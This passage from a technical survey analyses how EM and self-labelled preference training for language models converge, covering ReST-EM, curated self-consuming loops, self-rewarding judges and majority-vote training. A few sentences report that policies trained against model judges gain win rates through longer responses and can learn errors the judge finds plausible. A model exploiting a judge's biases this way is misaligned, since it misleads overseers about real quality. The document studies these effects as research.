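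Jin and colleagues also show that random starts can lead to such traps very often. They arrange the groups in two distant clusters, split each cluster into two smaller ones, and so on. EM can succeed only if the starting points are divided suitably among the clusters at every level. When each starting point is a randomly chosen observation, the chance of success is at most about 50% with four groups, 7.6% with eight and 0.12% with sixteen. The probability of failure approaches 1 exponentially as the number of groups grows. A version of EM that takes small gradient steps, as neural network training does, has the same problem. Jin and colleagues prove that this version almost never ends at an ordinary saddle, so its failures are probably due to false peaks.

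The problem is much easier with two groups. *Global Analysis of Expectation Maximization for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (Xu, Hsu and Maleki, 2016) proves that with unlimited data, EM finds the averages of two equally large groups from almost every starting point. The exceptions are starting points that favour neither group, from which EM gives both groups the same average. *Ten Steps of EM Suffice for Mixtures of Two Gaussians* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2016) calculates that if each average is one standard deviation from the midpoint between them, ten steps reduce the error to less than 1%, even from an infinitely distant starting point.

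*Randomly initialized EM algorithm for two-component Gaussian mixture achieves near optimality* (2019) extends these guarantees to finite samples and shows that the number of steps needed grows no faster than the square root of the sample size. *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* (2018) proves convergence from a random start when each group has its own linear relationship between inputs and a numerical outcome. These theorems concern numerical data, so they do not establish that EM finds two Bradley–Terry types from comparisons.

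The exceptional starts still matter for preference models. If two types start out identical, the E-step gives them equal responsibility for every vote, and the M-step keeps them identical. Li and colleagues start all of MoPLEx's types from the same base model with equal shares. The reward compares each type's policy with that base model, so it starts at zero for every response and every type. The types can separate only through random differences in training, such as the starting values of the small sets of weights that the method adds for each type. When the data identify the types, these differences only need to move EM away from the identical start. On a ridge, they also help determine which types EM finds.

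### Restarts, better starts and priors

A developer can often distinguish a bad optimum from unidentifiable types by running EM several times. If the runs reach different likelihoods, at least some are stuck at a bad optimum. If they reach the same likelihood with different types, the data probably do not identify the types. This check isn't conclusive, since several runs can get stuck at equally bad optima, and two neural networks rarely reach exactly the same likelihood.

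Restarts can get past bad local optima, because the developer can keep the run with the highest likelihood. The number of runs needed depends on how often a random start succeeds. At a success rate of 0.12%, a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 2,500 runs. On a likelihood ridge, restarts can show that different parameter values fit equally well, but they give the developer no basis for choosing among the runs.

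It takes less computation to find a good starting point with another method and then refine the estimate with EM. The method of moments chooses parameters that reproduce certain averages in the data, and spectral methods extract the types from the eigenvectors of tables showing how often different answers occur together. Jin and colleagues recommend starts of this kind for mixtures with many groups, and Zhao and colleagues developed a method of moments for two Plackett–Luce types. However, these methods need data with enough information about the types. In the example with one vote per rater, the only average is the 70% vote for A, and no two answers occur together.

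Priors do make a choice on the ridge. Dempster and colleagues show that if we add the logarithm of a prior density to the M-step objective, EM climbs the posterior density instead of the likelihood. In the voting example, suppose the prior density is proportional to

$$w(1-w)\,a(1-a)\,b(1-b),$$

which mildly discourages extreme values. With unlimited votes, the highest point on the ridge has two types that both pick A 70% of the time. A prior that strongly favours consistent raters instead selects a population in which 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B. More votes of the same kind will not reduce the influence of the prior on this choice. A prior therefore helps to recover the real types only if it contains accurate information about them, for example from a study that questioned each rater repeatedly.

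### Self-training with an outside reward

Some language-model self-training is a form of EM in which the hidden variable is the response itself. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, developed a method called ReST-EM for mathematics and programming problems. An automatic check gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The "observation" in EM is that the response succeeded, which under policy $\pi$ has probability $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$. The same lower bound gives two steps:

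- **E-step:** set $q(y \mid x)$ proportional to $r(x,y)\,\pi_t(y \mid x)$. In practice, the policy generates many responses and the check discards the incorrect ones.
- **M-step:** maximize the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ under $q$, which means fine-tuning the model on the responses that remain.

The reward stays the same in every round and does not depend on how the policy scores its own answers. If the steps were exact, the probability of a correct answer would never fall.

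The reward identifies which responses are correct, but the relative probabilities of the correct ones come from the initial policy. Suppose a policy gives one correct solution 15% of the time, another correct solution 5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. An exact step raises the two correct solutions to 75% and 25%, and later steps change nothing. If the initial percentages were reversed, the final ones would be too. This dependence on the initial policy doesn't matter to a developer who wants only correct answers, but it would matter to one who wanted the mix of solutions that people prefer.

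Singh and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems. The models improved more than they did when fine-tuned on human-written solutions, though the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because of overfitting. The procedure only approximates EM. Each M-step starts again from the base model, which limits drift but means the ascent guarantee no longer strictly applies.

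What the reward measures also matters. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues showed the model the correct answer and had it write a solution. This produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer alone would accept. They also describe earlier work by Huang and colleagues that replaced the correctness check with a majority vote among the model's own answers, so the observation itself comes from the model.

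### Training on the model's own judgements

Consider a judge that labels pairs by sampling from its own judgement distribution $p_{\theta_t}(v \mid x)$, where $v$ says which response won, and then trains on those labels. The expected gradient of the log-likelihood at the current parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v \mid x)\big]_{\theta=\theta_t} = \sum_v p_{\theta_t}(v \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(v \mid x)\big|_{\theta_t}}{p_{\theta_t}(v \mid x)}$$

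$$= \nabla_\theta \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid x)\Big|_{\theta_t} = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Every preference model is therefore a fixed point. A judge that prefers A 70% of the time produces labels that favour A 70% of the time, which is what it already predicts. The same is true of a judge that prefers A 30% of the time. Training for longer on the same labels doesn't help, because the expected log-likelihood is a constant minus the KL divergence from the old judgement distribution to the new one, so it is highest when the two are the same. A finite batch of labels adds random error but no information about people.

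A few human labels change the result. Suppose people prefer A 60% of the time, and in each round 10% of the labels come from people and 90% from the judge. If we refit the judge's win rate to the combined labels, it becomes

$$p_{t+1} = 0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9\,p_t.$$

This is EM with 90% of the labels missing. A judge that starts at 70% reaches 63.5% after ten rounds and eventually converges to 60%. A judge that starts at 30% also converges to 60%, because the human labels alone determine the limit. The judge's labels only slow convergence. Dempster and colleagues prove in general that EM converges more slowly when more information is missing. When every label comes from the judge, all the information is missing and the judge stays at its starting percentage.

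Taking only the most likely label breaks the fixed point. Under Bradley–Terry with a utility gap $u$, a label for A raises the gap with gradient $1-\sigma(u)$, and a label for B lowers it with gradient $\sigma(u)$. When A's win rate is 70%, these are 0.3 and 0.7. If the labels are sampled at that rate, the expected gradient is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If the judge always records its most likely verdict, every label favours A and the gradient is 0.3, so the gap grows. A judge that starts with A at 30% moves towards B at the same rate. In both cases, the judge becomes more certain without any new evidence about which response people prefer.

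Some evidence from speech recognition suggests that escaping the fixed point is not enough. Xu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Pseudo-Labeling for Speech Recognition*, trained a model on 100 hours of transcribed speech and on its own transcriptions of another 360 hours. They describe the same zero gradient for sampled labels, and note that speech systems usually take the most likely transcription instead. They also used a separate language model to help choose the transcriptions, and distorted the recordings during training. The error rate fell sharply with both additions, but with neither, the untranscribed speech provided no benefit, even though the model was using its most likely transcriptions.

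The separate language model added information from written text, and the distortions added the assumption that a distorted recording contains the same words as the original. One could train a preference judge under a similar assumption, that its verdict should stay the same when the two responses swap places. But a judge that consistently prefers response A in either order would satisfy this assumption, and so would one that consistently prefers response B.

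The zero-gradient result applies when training adjusts the same probabilities that produced the labels. In the loop of Yuan and colleagues, DPO instead adjusts the probabilities of the responses themselves. Suppose the judge prefers A with probability $p_J$ and labels pairs by sampling. If $h$ is the reward gap implied by the policy, the expected DPO gradient is

$$\big(p_J - \sigma(h)\big)\,\nabla_\theta h.$$

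When the current policy is also the reference policy, $h$ is zero and $\sigma(h)$ is 50%, so the policy moves unless the judge's win rate is also 50%. It stops moving when its implied win rate equals the judge's. The policy can therefore change a lot during a round in which it only copies the judge's preferences.

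## What does training on self-labelled comparisons converge to?

If training succeeds, one round of DPO ends when the policy's implied win rates match the judge's. Many self-labelling loops then repeat the process with the updated policy as the new reference, so the policy keeps changing. What it converges to depends on whether the judge stays the same or changes along with the policy.

### A fixed judge

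*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) starts from a loop that already exists on the web. Image generators such as Midjourney usually show four images per prompt, and the user picks the best one to enlarge. A public dataset, JourneyDB, collects the chosen images, and later models can train on them.

In the mathematical version, the current policy $\pi_t$ produces $K$ candidates. A judge with fixed utilities $r$ picks one, with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, and the next policy learns to reproduce the picks. Averaging over the possible competitors $y_1,\dots,y_{K-1}$ gives

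$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(y_j)}}\right].$$

With many candidates, the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^{r}$ under the current policy, so the update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\,\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

Each round multiplies a response's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales. Suppose the multipliers $e^r$ are 1 for response A, 2 for B and 4 for C, and the policy starts out uniform:

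| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 19.0% | 76.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 11.0% | 87.7% |

With only two candidates, each round multiplies a response's probability by twice its Borda count against alternatives drawn from the current policy. A response's probability can therefore at most double in a round, so progress is slower. In the same example, the three responses have probabilities of 8.2%, 26.9% and 64.9% after three rounds.

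DPO behaves the same way if the judge's labels obey Bradley–Terry and each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Exact training then multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which matches the many-candidate update when $\beta = 1$. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds of their update are equivalent to one round of KL-regularized training with a penalty weight of $1/t$, so resetting the reference gradually removes the penalty. If the original reference is kept, ten exact rounds produce the same policy as one.

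### What the limit reveals, and what the path reveals

Responses with the same reward have the same multiplier, so their relative probabilities never change. The probability of any response with less than the highest reward shrinks towards zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward responses and rescaled to sum to one. The theorem requires the starting policy to give those responses some probability.

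The result depends on the initial policy. If the judge rates a formal and a casual version of C equally, the two keep their initial proportions, as correct solutions do in ReST-EM, even if people much prefer one of them. A response that the initial policy never produces can't appear later, however highly the judge would rate it. A very rare response can win in theory, but only slowly. C's odds against B double every round, so if C starts at one in a million and B makes up nearly everything else, C needs about 20 rounds to catch up. With a realistic number of samples, the loop might never produce C at all.

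The limit contains little information about the judge. Multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 lead to the same final policy as multipliers of 3, 1 and 3.1, because C comes first in both cases. The path is much more informative. Taking logarithms of the update gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} = r(y) - \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{r}],$$

and the last term is the same for every response to the prompt. In the first round of the example, C's probability grows by a factor of 1.71 and A's shrinks by a factor of 0.43. The ratio of these factors is 4, so C's utility is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, higher than A's. Two successive policies therefore reveal all the judge's utilities up to a constant. These are the same utilities that its win rates would reveal.

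Ferbach and colleagues also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 that won comparisons scored by an image classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes, as the theorem predicts. They then rewarded the probability the classifier gave to its top class, whichever class that was. This reward isn't tied to a particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal.

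### Raters who disagree

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the analysis to selection by people with different preferences. With many candidates, the multiplier for a response becomes the average of its exponentiated utility across raters,

$$Q(y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{raters}}\big[e^{u(y)}\big],$$

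and the policy converges to the starting distribution restricted to the responses with the highest $Q$. This is a different target from average utility. Suppose response A has a utility of 1 for everyone, while B has a utility of 3 for 10% of raters and 0 for the rest:

| | Average utility | Share of raters with higher utility for it | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 90% | 2.72 |
| B | 0.3 | 10% | 2.91 |

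The loop converges to B. Going from an even split to 99% B takes about 70 rounds because the two values of $Q$ are close.

This result depends on a detail of the model. Zhao and colleagues draw the rater's individual deviation separately for each candidate, as if a different person scored each one. If one person instead looks at all the candidates and chooses, and a share $w_j$ of people have utilities $u_j$, the update is

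$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\sum_j w_j\,\frac{e^{u_j(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{u_j}]}.$$

This has the same form as an EM update for the shares in a mixture with known components. In the example, it converges to 98.3% A and 1.7% B from any starting point that includes both. The final policy therefore still gives the minority's favourite some probability, but much less than 10%.

Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change any of that person's choices, and it doesn't change the second version's update either. But it can change where the loop with separate scores converges. For example, adding 1 to both utilities of the 90% who prefer A raises $Q$ to 6.92 for A and 4.46 for B, so that loop would converge to A instead of B.

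For a finite number of candidates, including pairs, Zhao and colleagues' convergence proof requires the deviations to have the same distribution for every response. $Q$ is then a constant times $e^r$, and disagreement doesn't affect which response wins. The theorem for pairs therefore doesn't cover cases like the one in the table.

They also show that the limit can be extremely sensitive to the rewards. If two responses have multipliers of 4 and 3.99, the policy eventually gives only the first, but raising the second multiplier to 4.01 makes it eventually give only the second. The effect is small over a realistic number of rounds. For example, ten rounds with multipliers of 4 and 3.99 turn an even split into 50.6% and 49.4%. Mixing in data from a fixed source each round can also make the limit stable.

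Developers and users may both select responses, with different aims. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a model's owner filters its outputs before training and the public then decides which outputs to share. If the owner and the public share some top-rated responses, the policy converges to the starting distribution restricted to those responses. If they share none, the paper concludes that the owner's favourites survive and the public can only influence which of them do.

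The conclusion about the owner depends on how the two selections combine. Suppose each new model trains only on responses that passed both, and each selection has many candidates. A response's overall multiplier is then the product of its two multipliers, whichever selection comes first. If the owner's multipliers for three responses are 4, 3 and 1 and the public's are 1, 3 and 4, the products are 4, 9 and 4. The loop then converges to the second response, which is neither the owner's favourite nor the public's.

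Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the owner and the public have different favourites, no loop of this kind can meet three requirements at once: keep producing the separate favourites of both, give both equal influence, and reach a limit that doesn't depend on the starting policy. But in every limit they derive, at least one side's separate favourites disappear, so the loop fails the first requirement regardless of the other two.

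### When the policy's own probabilities are the reward

Now let the judge change with the policy. In the loop that Fu and colleagues study, the reward is the current policy's own log-probability. Substituting it into the formula for the best KL-regularized policy, with the current policy as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

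Here $\beta$ is the weight on the KL penalty, as in Fu and colleagues' training loss and proofs. They write the weight as $1/\beta$ when they state the objective.

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales. With $\beta = 1$ the power is 2, and three responses that start at 50%, 30% and 20% develop as follows:

| Round | Power of the initial probabilities | A | B | C |
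|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 8 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

If the judge kept using the initial policy's log-probabilities, the powers would be 2, 3 and 4, and the third round would give the figures that the second round gives now. Updating the judge each round speeds up convergence, but in both cases the policy converges to the response that had the highest probability under the initial policy, or to an even split if several are exactly tied.

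People's preferences do not enter this calculation. The policies, pairs and rewards in every round would be the same whether everyone preferred A or everyone preferred C, so they cannot be used to tell which is true. With a fixed outside judge, a developer could at least recover the judge's utilities from the path. Here, a developer who knows the initial policy and $\beta$ can calculate the whole path in advance, so running the loop adds no information, even about the model.

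The policy may not even converge to the answer it originally gave most often, because the reward applies to exact wordings. Suppose a policy gives one answer 80% of the time, spread evenly over 100 wordings with a probability of 0.8% each, and another answer 20% of the time, always in the same words. After one round with a power of 2, the first answer falls to 13.8% and the second rises to 86.2%. Log-probability also tends to be higher for short responses, as in the simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues.

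Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of process sharpening. The term covers any training that moves a model towards responses that score higher under its own reward, which may be log-probability, a measure of confidence or the model's own judgement of the response. They accept that self-training can't create information the model doesn't have, but suggest that it might still help for a computational reason. Evaluating a response is often easier than finding a good one, so a model may recognize good responses that it rarely produces, and sharpening makes those responses easier to produce.

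This works only if the responses with the highest self-reward are also good. Huang and colleagues call that condition a tacit assumption when the reward is log-probability. It has some support in mathematics, where the model Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones. That result doesn't establish that probability also correlates with people's preferences about tone, length or caution.

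*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), which studies majority votes and other rewards that come from the model itself, also finds that these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution. But the derivation for a single prompt leaves out the parameters that prompts share. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) analyses many problems that share a parameter, such as a general bias towards one answer, when the reward is agreement with the model's majority vote. With $N$ problems, each problem's own parameters receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives the signal from all of them. If the model is still undecided on enough problems, a small shared bias can grow until every problem gets the same answer. The answer the model initially favours on a given prompt can therefore lose to a bias from other prompts, which may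 have nothing to do with people's preferences.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues present their theorems as an explanation of why self-rewarding works. The main quantity is the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's own most likely response to prompt $x$. It equals 1 if the policy is certain on every prompt and 2 if its favourite always has a probability of 50%. Long responses can make it very large. If a response has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

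One theorem gives a lower bound on how often a single round must fail. For any algorithm that uses $n$ samples, there is a difficult case in which the new policy gives its favourite response a probability of at most 50% on a share of prompts of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from and $\kappa_0$ describes the initial policy. The threshold of 50% has a practical meaning. If a response has a probability above 50%, a model that always picks the most likely next token will find it. Below that, it may not. For instance, three responses with probabilities of 20% might all begin with the same word, while the favourite, at 40%, begins with another. Choosing the likelier first word then rules out the favourite.

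The theorem refers to the new policy's own favourite, but the proof concerns the initial policy's favourite. This matters because an algorithm that ignored the data and always gave the same response would assign its own favourite probability one without using any samples. The proof shows that identifying the initial policy's favourite takes many samples when that policy is close to indifferent.

The theorem about repeated rounds makes several assumptions:

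- The best policy for the KL-regularized objective is one that the algorithm can choose.
- On every prompt and in every round, including the start, the policy gives its favourite a probability of at least $c$.
- The log-probability of the favourite exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$.
- The weight on the KL penalty is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs per round.

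Then, after $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the policy gives its own favourite a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most of the order of

$$\frac{c^{-1/2} + q^{\,T-1}\kappa_0^{1/2}}{\gamma\,\delta\,n^{1/2}}, \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-1/2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The second term in the numerator is the influence of the initial policy, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

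However, the second term is never larger than the first, because $c$ also applies to the initial policy and so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. Suppose the initial policy's most likely response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, its confidence never falls below 1%, and $n$ is 10,000. The numerator is then 20 after one round, 13.0 after two, 10.9 after three and 10 in the limit. Repeating the process can improve this guarantee by at most a factor of two, so the theorem doesn't show that many rounds can succeed where a single round fails.

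The assumption about the KL penalty explains why one round can have such a large effect. With 10,000 pairs and a weight of 0.01, a single exact round raises every probability to the power 101, which moves nearly all the probability to the favourite. Under the opposite reading of $\beta$, the power would be 1.01 and a favourite at 50% would rise only to 50.2%. The guarantee could not hold in that case, which confirms that the theorem uses the convention in the proofs.

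"Performance" in these results means confidence. A policy that is completely certain of a harmful answer to every prompt has a condition number of 1, the best possible value. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they also describe the result as a safeguard against model collapse, in which a model becomes narrow and overconfident. An upper bound on the condition number can't provide that safeguard, because a collapsed model also has a low condition number.

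Nor does forgetting a poor condition number mean forgetting the initial favourite:

| Initial policy (A, B, C) | Condition number | Rounds until one response exceeds 90%, with a power of 2 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 2.0 | 3 | A |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 2.0 | 3 | C |
| 34%, 33%, 33% | 2.9 | 7 | A |

The first two policies have the same condition number but converge to opposite limits. The third starts almost indifferent, but its one-point preference for A determines its limit, and a few extra rounds make it as confident as the others.

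The proof bounds how often the new policy gives less than $1-\delta$ probability to the previous policy's favourite response. Any response with more than half the probability is the favourite, so if the bound is small, the favourite stays the same on most prompts from one round to the next. Sampling noise can change the favourite when two responses are nearly tied, but nothing makes the change more likely to favour the response people prefer.

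### Judges with written criteria

In the loop of Yuan and colleagues, the reward comes from a grading prompt and is not simply log-probability. If $r_t$ is the score that the policy gives in round $t$, exact KL-regularized training with a resetting reference leads to

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t(x,y)\right).$$

Under such a judge, the option that starts out most probable can become the least probable. Suppose the policy again gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the grading prompt leads it to score C highest, with fixed multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 respectively in each round. After three rounds the probabilities are 3.2%, 15.3% and 81.5%. Under the log-probability reward, A would have risen to 98.3%.

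A grading prompt can therefore draw on knowledge that has little influence on what the model normally writes, and its human-written criteria can add information from outside the model. The theorems about log-probability do not apply to this loop. Fu and colleagues note that their exponential decay matches the early gains and later plateau in experiments with such judges, but many other processes would produce the same pattern.

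The scores are unlikely to stay fixed, because training changes the same weights that produce them. No general formula describes how the judge will change. But judges do seem to favour text that they find probable, as Awuni and colleagues found, so a simple model is a score with two parts,

$$r_t(x,y) = s(x,y) + k\log\pi_t(y\mid x),$$

where $s$ reflects the written criteria and $k$ is the strength of the preference for familiar text. For two responses A and B, let $\ell_t$ be the log-odds that the policy gives B rather than A, and let $\Delta s$ be B's advantage under the criteria. Then

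$$\ell_{t+1} = \left(1+\frac{k}{\beta}\right)\ell_t + \frac{\Delta s}{\beta}.$$

If $k$ is positive, B wins only if its initial log-odds are above $-\Delta s/k$. With $\Delta s = 1$, $k = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, this means that B must start with a probability of at least 11.9%:

| B's probability | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts above the threshold | 20% | 25.4% | 35.0% | 51.8% | 75.2% | 93.5% |
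| Starts below the threshold | 10% | 9.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |

The criteria favour B by the same amount in both rows. In the second row, the judge's preference for familiar text already outweighs the criteria in the first round, and its effect grows as B becomes rarer.

A developer who sees only the final policy can't tell whether the criteria or familiarity decided the outcome. If the judge follows this simple model, the developer can tell from how the policy changes between rounds. In the first row, the log-odds rise by 0.307 in the first round and 0.460 in the second, which is enough to solve for $k/\beta = 0.5$ and $\Delta s/\beta = 1$.

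## What have experiments with self-labelled training found?

Self-labelling loops with a grading prompt often produce policies that other language models rate more highly. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B model won 9.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo before any self-labelled training, 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. GPT-4 judged the responses to the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The average response also became 2.3 times as long. The loop did little to improve the model's mathematics and logical reasoning, so the researchers suggested that it mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

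Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them. Each round of self-labelled training increased the model's advantage over a baseline trained without grading examples or self-labelling. On a test set of 541 examples, they also measured how often the model's grades put two responses in the same order as human annotators had. Fine-tuning on the human-filtered grading examples raised this agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-labelling then added only 3 percentage points. Most of the improvement in predicting human rankings therefore came from the examples that contained human information.

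### Consistency and collapse in preference training

Zhou and colleagues ran three rounds on Mistral 7B, with 4,000 prompts per round. Their main measure was AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long responses. The judge was a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Source of the preference labels | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
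| Grading prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Reward implicit in DPO | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| External reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Both internal measures, trained to agree | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

When a model acted as a judge, its judgments disagreed with its implicit DPO rewards on about half of all pairs. The method in the last row addresses this by adding a loss that pushes the two measures towards confident agreement and by training the policy only on pairs where they agree. It also averages over several grading prompts and penalizes length in some rounds. Removing any one component in the third round lowered the score by at most 2.5 points.

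Adjusting for length greatly changes the results for plain self-rewarding. With Mistral 7B Instruct, a stronger starting model, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4% over three rounds, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. Responses became almost twice as long.

Agreement between the two internal measures made labels more accurate on RewardBench. But both measures come from the same weights, so training them to agree can't reveal a mistake they share.

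Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested newer models on safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They used GPT-5 to judge which answers were good and whether the policy's own verdicts were right. After three rounds, the share of good answers had risen from 89.9% to 92.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 86.6% to 90.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Qwen 3 4B also improved. Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and its agreement with GPT-5 fell from 71.8% to 44.4%.

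To find out how much the initial agreement matters, Zhu and colleagues deliberately flipped some of the correct labels that Llama 3.1 8B gave itself:

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Change in good answers after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no labels flipped) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 76.3% | −6.1 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A judge that is right three-quarters of the time can still make the policy worse. Much of the harm comes from updating the judge along with the policy. At 72.1% initial agreement, the share of good answers fell by 12.8 points after the first round when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed. The level of initial agreement below which training makes the policy worse varies with the model and the task.

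### Why win rates can rise without recovery

None of these benchmarks can show by itself that a loop has recovered human preferences. If we treat the AlpacaEval result of Yuan and colleagues as a single Bradley–Terry comparison, the increase in win rate from 9.9% to 20.4% corresponds to a utility gain of about 0.85, with GPT-4 as the judge. The same increase could come entirely from qualities that people value or entirely from GPT-4's bias toward longer responses.

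Yang and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity when a judge picks its own response, because the response may be better or the judge may favour its own writing. Using a different model as the judge removes the most direct form of this problem, but not biases that the two models share. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) warns that training against a judge without reference answers can produce errors that the judge finds plausible.

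Human judges would remove this source of doubt, but a higher win rate still wouldn't show that the policy matches the distribution of human preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. One policy always gives A, and another gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. If randomly chosen people compare their responses, and identical responses count as half a win for each, the first policy wins 54% of the time, even though only the second reflects the minority's preference.

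### Majority votes on problems with known answers

The effects of self-labelling are easier to study when researchers know the right answers but withhold them from training. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a self-labelling method in which the policy answers each problem several times and the most common answer becomes the label. Each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the same reward and predicts that the method will help as long as majority votes are more accurate than single answers.

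The most detailed study is *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* by He, Zuo and colleagues. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) is training on tasks with checkable answers. The study explicitly excludes general self-rewarding methods such as Yuan and colleagues', so applying its results to preferences requires further argument.

Its main theorem concerns a single problem. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer in round $k$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and the current policy as the reference, an exact update would multiply the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update covers only a fraction $\eta_k$ of the distance:

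$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\left(\frac{p_k e^{1/\beta}}{p_k e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p_k} - p_k\right)$$

The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises in every round. Under these assumptions, this probability converges to 1. Responses that reach the majority answer keep their initial relative probabilities, and the probability of every other response converges to 0.

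The second assumption is too weak as stated. A probability that goes from 60% to 65%, then 67.5%, and so on towards 70% rises in every round but never approaches 1. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition, that $\eta_k$ never falls below some positive minimum $\eta_{\min}$. Once the policy is nearly certain, the remaining probability of other answers then shrinks in each round by a factor of at most about

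$$1 - \eta_{\min}\left(1 - e^{-1/\beta}\right).$$

The rate in the main text, $e^{-1/\beta}$, applies only if every update is exact.

He and colleagues checked the prediction on four mathematics problems with 1,024 samples per round. Each problem's most common answer started with a probability between 7% and 15%, and after 50 steps all four had reached at least 98.5%. The majority answer never changed, but it can with fewer samples. If a policy gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, a vote among eight samples picks the less likely one about 39% of the time, with ties broken at random.

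Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this sampling error from the case in which the policy's most likely answer is itself wrong. They study DPO on preference pairs built from majority votes, where the winner is a response with the majority answer and the loser is one with a different answer. More samples reduce the sampling error, but if the policy's most likely answer is wrong, they also make that answer more likely to win the vote. They conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without external supervision, because it can look just as decisive as a right one.

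### Early gains and later collapse

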